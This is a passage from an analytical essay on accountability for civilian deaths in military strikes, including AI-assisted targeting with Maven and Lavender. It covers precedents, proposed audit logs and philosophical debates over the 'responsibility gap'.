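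Roy Krieger, a lawyer for one of the seven, called it "manifestly unjust" to punish individuals for a systemic failure. He had a point, because the CIA admitted it had no formal procedures for preparing target packages. But the lack of procedures doesn't excuse everyone equally. The officer who used an unsuitable method could at least have disclosed it, and the managers could have asked about it. Those who had left the embassy's old address in the military databases don't seem to have been publicly punished.

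In Kunduz, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters just before firing, but nobody there noticed that they matched an entry on the list. The military disciplined a general and 15 others with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. His definition is narrower than the one in the Galić judgment, which includes recklessness.

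After the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general found errors and confirmation bias but no violation of law. The Pentagon announced in December 2021 that it would not punish anyone. Its spokesman described a breakdown in process rather than negligence or misconduct, a description that could fit almost any mistake to which several people contributed.

These cases do not suggest that anyone would be punished for an error made years before the Minab strike. The errors that led to discipline were weeks old in Belgrade and minutes or hours old in Kunduz, and the people responsible were still easy to identify.

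The size of a payment seems to depend partly on who seeks it. China was a nuclear power whose embassy the United States had destroyed, and Iran had a case before an international court. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, the families of the 156 people killed in Minab would receive $936,000 in total. At the Flight 655 settlement's rate of $150,000 for a victim who earned no wages, they would receive $23.4 million.

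### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and the missing record

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was a 20-year-old construction student in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. One missile hit a parked car a few meters from al-Rawi and killed him. His brother Anmar told Airwars that the family took two days to gather his remains (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

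Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. In 2025 the military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent the family a letter of condolence that did not explain what had happened. Anmar said the family had received no money from the United States.

Airwars and The Independent then asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting, but later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The two answers are compatible only if the first meant that nobody had found a record of AI use. The lack of a record is weak evidence that AI was not involved if the military keeps no reliable records.

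Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent in *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the answer implied the military could not trace the information that led to a strike. This is a fair criticism of its records, but it does not confirm that al-Rawi was a victim of AI-assisted targeting. Moore was describing the operation in general, and people may have found this car without Maven.

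Even proof that Maven found the car would not show that Maven caused al-Rawi's death. If the car was a valid target and al-Rawi was standing beside it, the mistake may have been in the estimate of civilian harm or in the timing. Central Command said it had found no errors in the vetting or in that estimate. It has not publicly explained why the car was a target.

A useful log would give each strike a number that links it to the approval, the nomination and the first report or image in which a person or program identified the target. If Maven detected the car, the log would also store the image, the time, the model's version and its score. If an analyst entered the car at 2:00 and Maven first detected it at 2:20, Maven did not find the target, though it may have made the analyst more confident. If Maven detected the car first, the log should also show whether the analyst had opened that detection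 before entering the car.

For Minab, the log would have to go back much further. Investigators would need every version of the school's record, the name of each person who reviewed it, and a list of the images each reviewer opened and the warnings they dismissed. Militaries should therefore keep these entries for as long as the target record exists and for some years after any strike.

All of this could be done with existing methods. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, according to Airwars. The military would have to keep that disclosure attached when someone copies the information into a target folder. Bo suggests blockchain-based audit trails, which make later changes easy to detect. Having an outside office keep a copy might be a simpler way to detect them.

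A log cannot show what an officer believed. It may record that the officer closed a warning after two seconds, but not that the officer had checked the building in another program the day before. Investigators would also have to interview the officer.

### Can a machine leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behavior well enough. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

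Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a programmer who warned users that the weapon could make mistakes is not to blame for them, and that a commander cannot fairly be blamed for a choice that was really the machine's own. He also thought punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Since he believed a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

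Minab does not fit this argument well. A program that retrieves buildings labeled as naval facilities will predictably retrieve a school with that label. Lavender fits better, because its engineers may not have known which features had raised a particular man's score. But given the reported 10% error rate, the military could predict that thousands of people would be wrongly marked, even if not which ones.

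*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), by Johannes Himmelreich, challenges the argument for a responsibility gap. It argues that commanders do have control over whether such weapons cause harm, and can be morally responsible for what happens under their command. This reply is even stronger for Lavender, because officers chose the threshold and approved the strikes. A defender of the gap could answer that choosing a threshold gives someone control over the number of errors but not over the death of a particular civilian. That seems to limit the commander's responsibility rather than remove it, since someone who knowingly accepts a 10% error rate can be blamed for accepting it.

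A gap in accountability could remain if a model failed in a way that careful testing would not have revealed. But this would not apply if nobody tested the model, because somebody chose to use it untested.

An older idea, "the problem of many hands", describes Minab better. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase in 1980 for the difficulty of finding out who is responsible when many officials contribute to a decision. He argued that each official could still be responsible for their own contribution. In Minab, one person's contribution may have been a review that took a minute, and another's a decision to cut nine of ten jobs. Most criminal charges fit such contributions badly, but a published inquiry can describe each one.

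Madeleine Clare Elish worried that blame would fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. In target review, the operator could be a junior officer who had a minute to approve a target folder.

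The earlier cases support Elish only in part. After Kunduz, much of the blame fell on people close to the attack, though some fell on a general. After Belgrade, the CIA dismissed the officer who had guessed the location, and the bomber's crew were not blamed. After Kabul, even the people closest to the strike were not punished. Her argument is best read as a warning about what can happen when nobody has recorded the earlier choices. A log could protect the last officer in the chain by showing how little time and information they had.

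### Baker and Khlaaf on blaming AI

Kevin Baker, who writes Artificial Bureaucracy, argues that calling Minab an "AI problem" gives the people responsible "a place to hide". Reporters and politicians asked whether Claude had chosen the school and paid less attention to who had started the war and shortened the targeting process. Baker also thinks that "decision" used to mean a choice for which someone could be held accountable, but that people now use it for a program's output.

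Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that AI systems are "often used to launder accountability". One reason is that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a target came from AI, or why the model produced it. She would hold responsible the designers and those who deploy the systems knowing how unreliable they are.

Baker and Khlaaf agree that people are responsible. Their disagreement is more about whether asking what the AI did helps to find those people. Baker's case is strongest on the first weeks after Minab, when the argument about Claude drew attention away from a label that people had failed to correct for ten years. Khlaaf's is strongest on al-Rawi, where the military could not say what its software had contributed. But that was because somebody had set up a process that kept no record of it, not because the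 model was too complex to understand.

American officials have not tried to excuse the Minab strike by saying that AI chose the school. But their insistence that people make the final decisions can also obscure who is responsible, because "human error" suggests a tired analyst rather than a secretary who cut the staff. Baker quotes an opposite claim from Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells the software. Karp wrote that "software is now at the helm".

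Investigators therefore have to ask about both the software and the people who chose to rely on it. If Maven displayed the school without the date of its imagery, they should ask who designed that screen and who accepted it. If it displayed a warning, they should ask who dismissed it and what orders that person had. They may find the answers about the warning in Maven's logs, but the answers about the screen are more likely to be in contracts, emails and meeting minutes.
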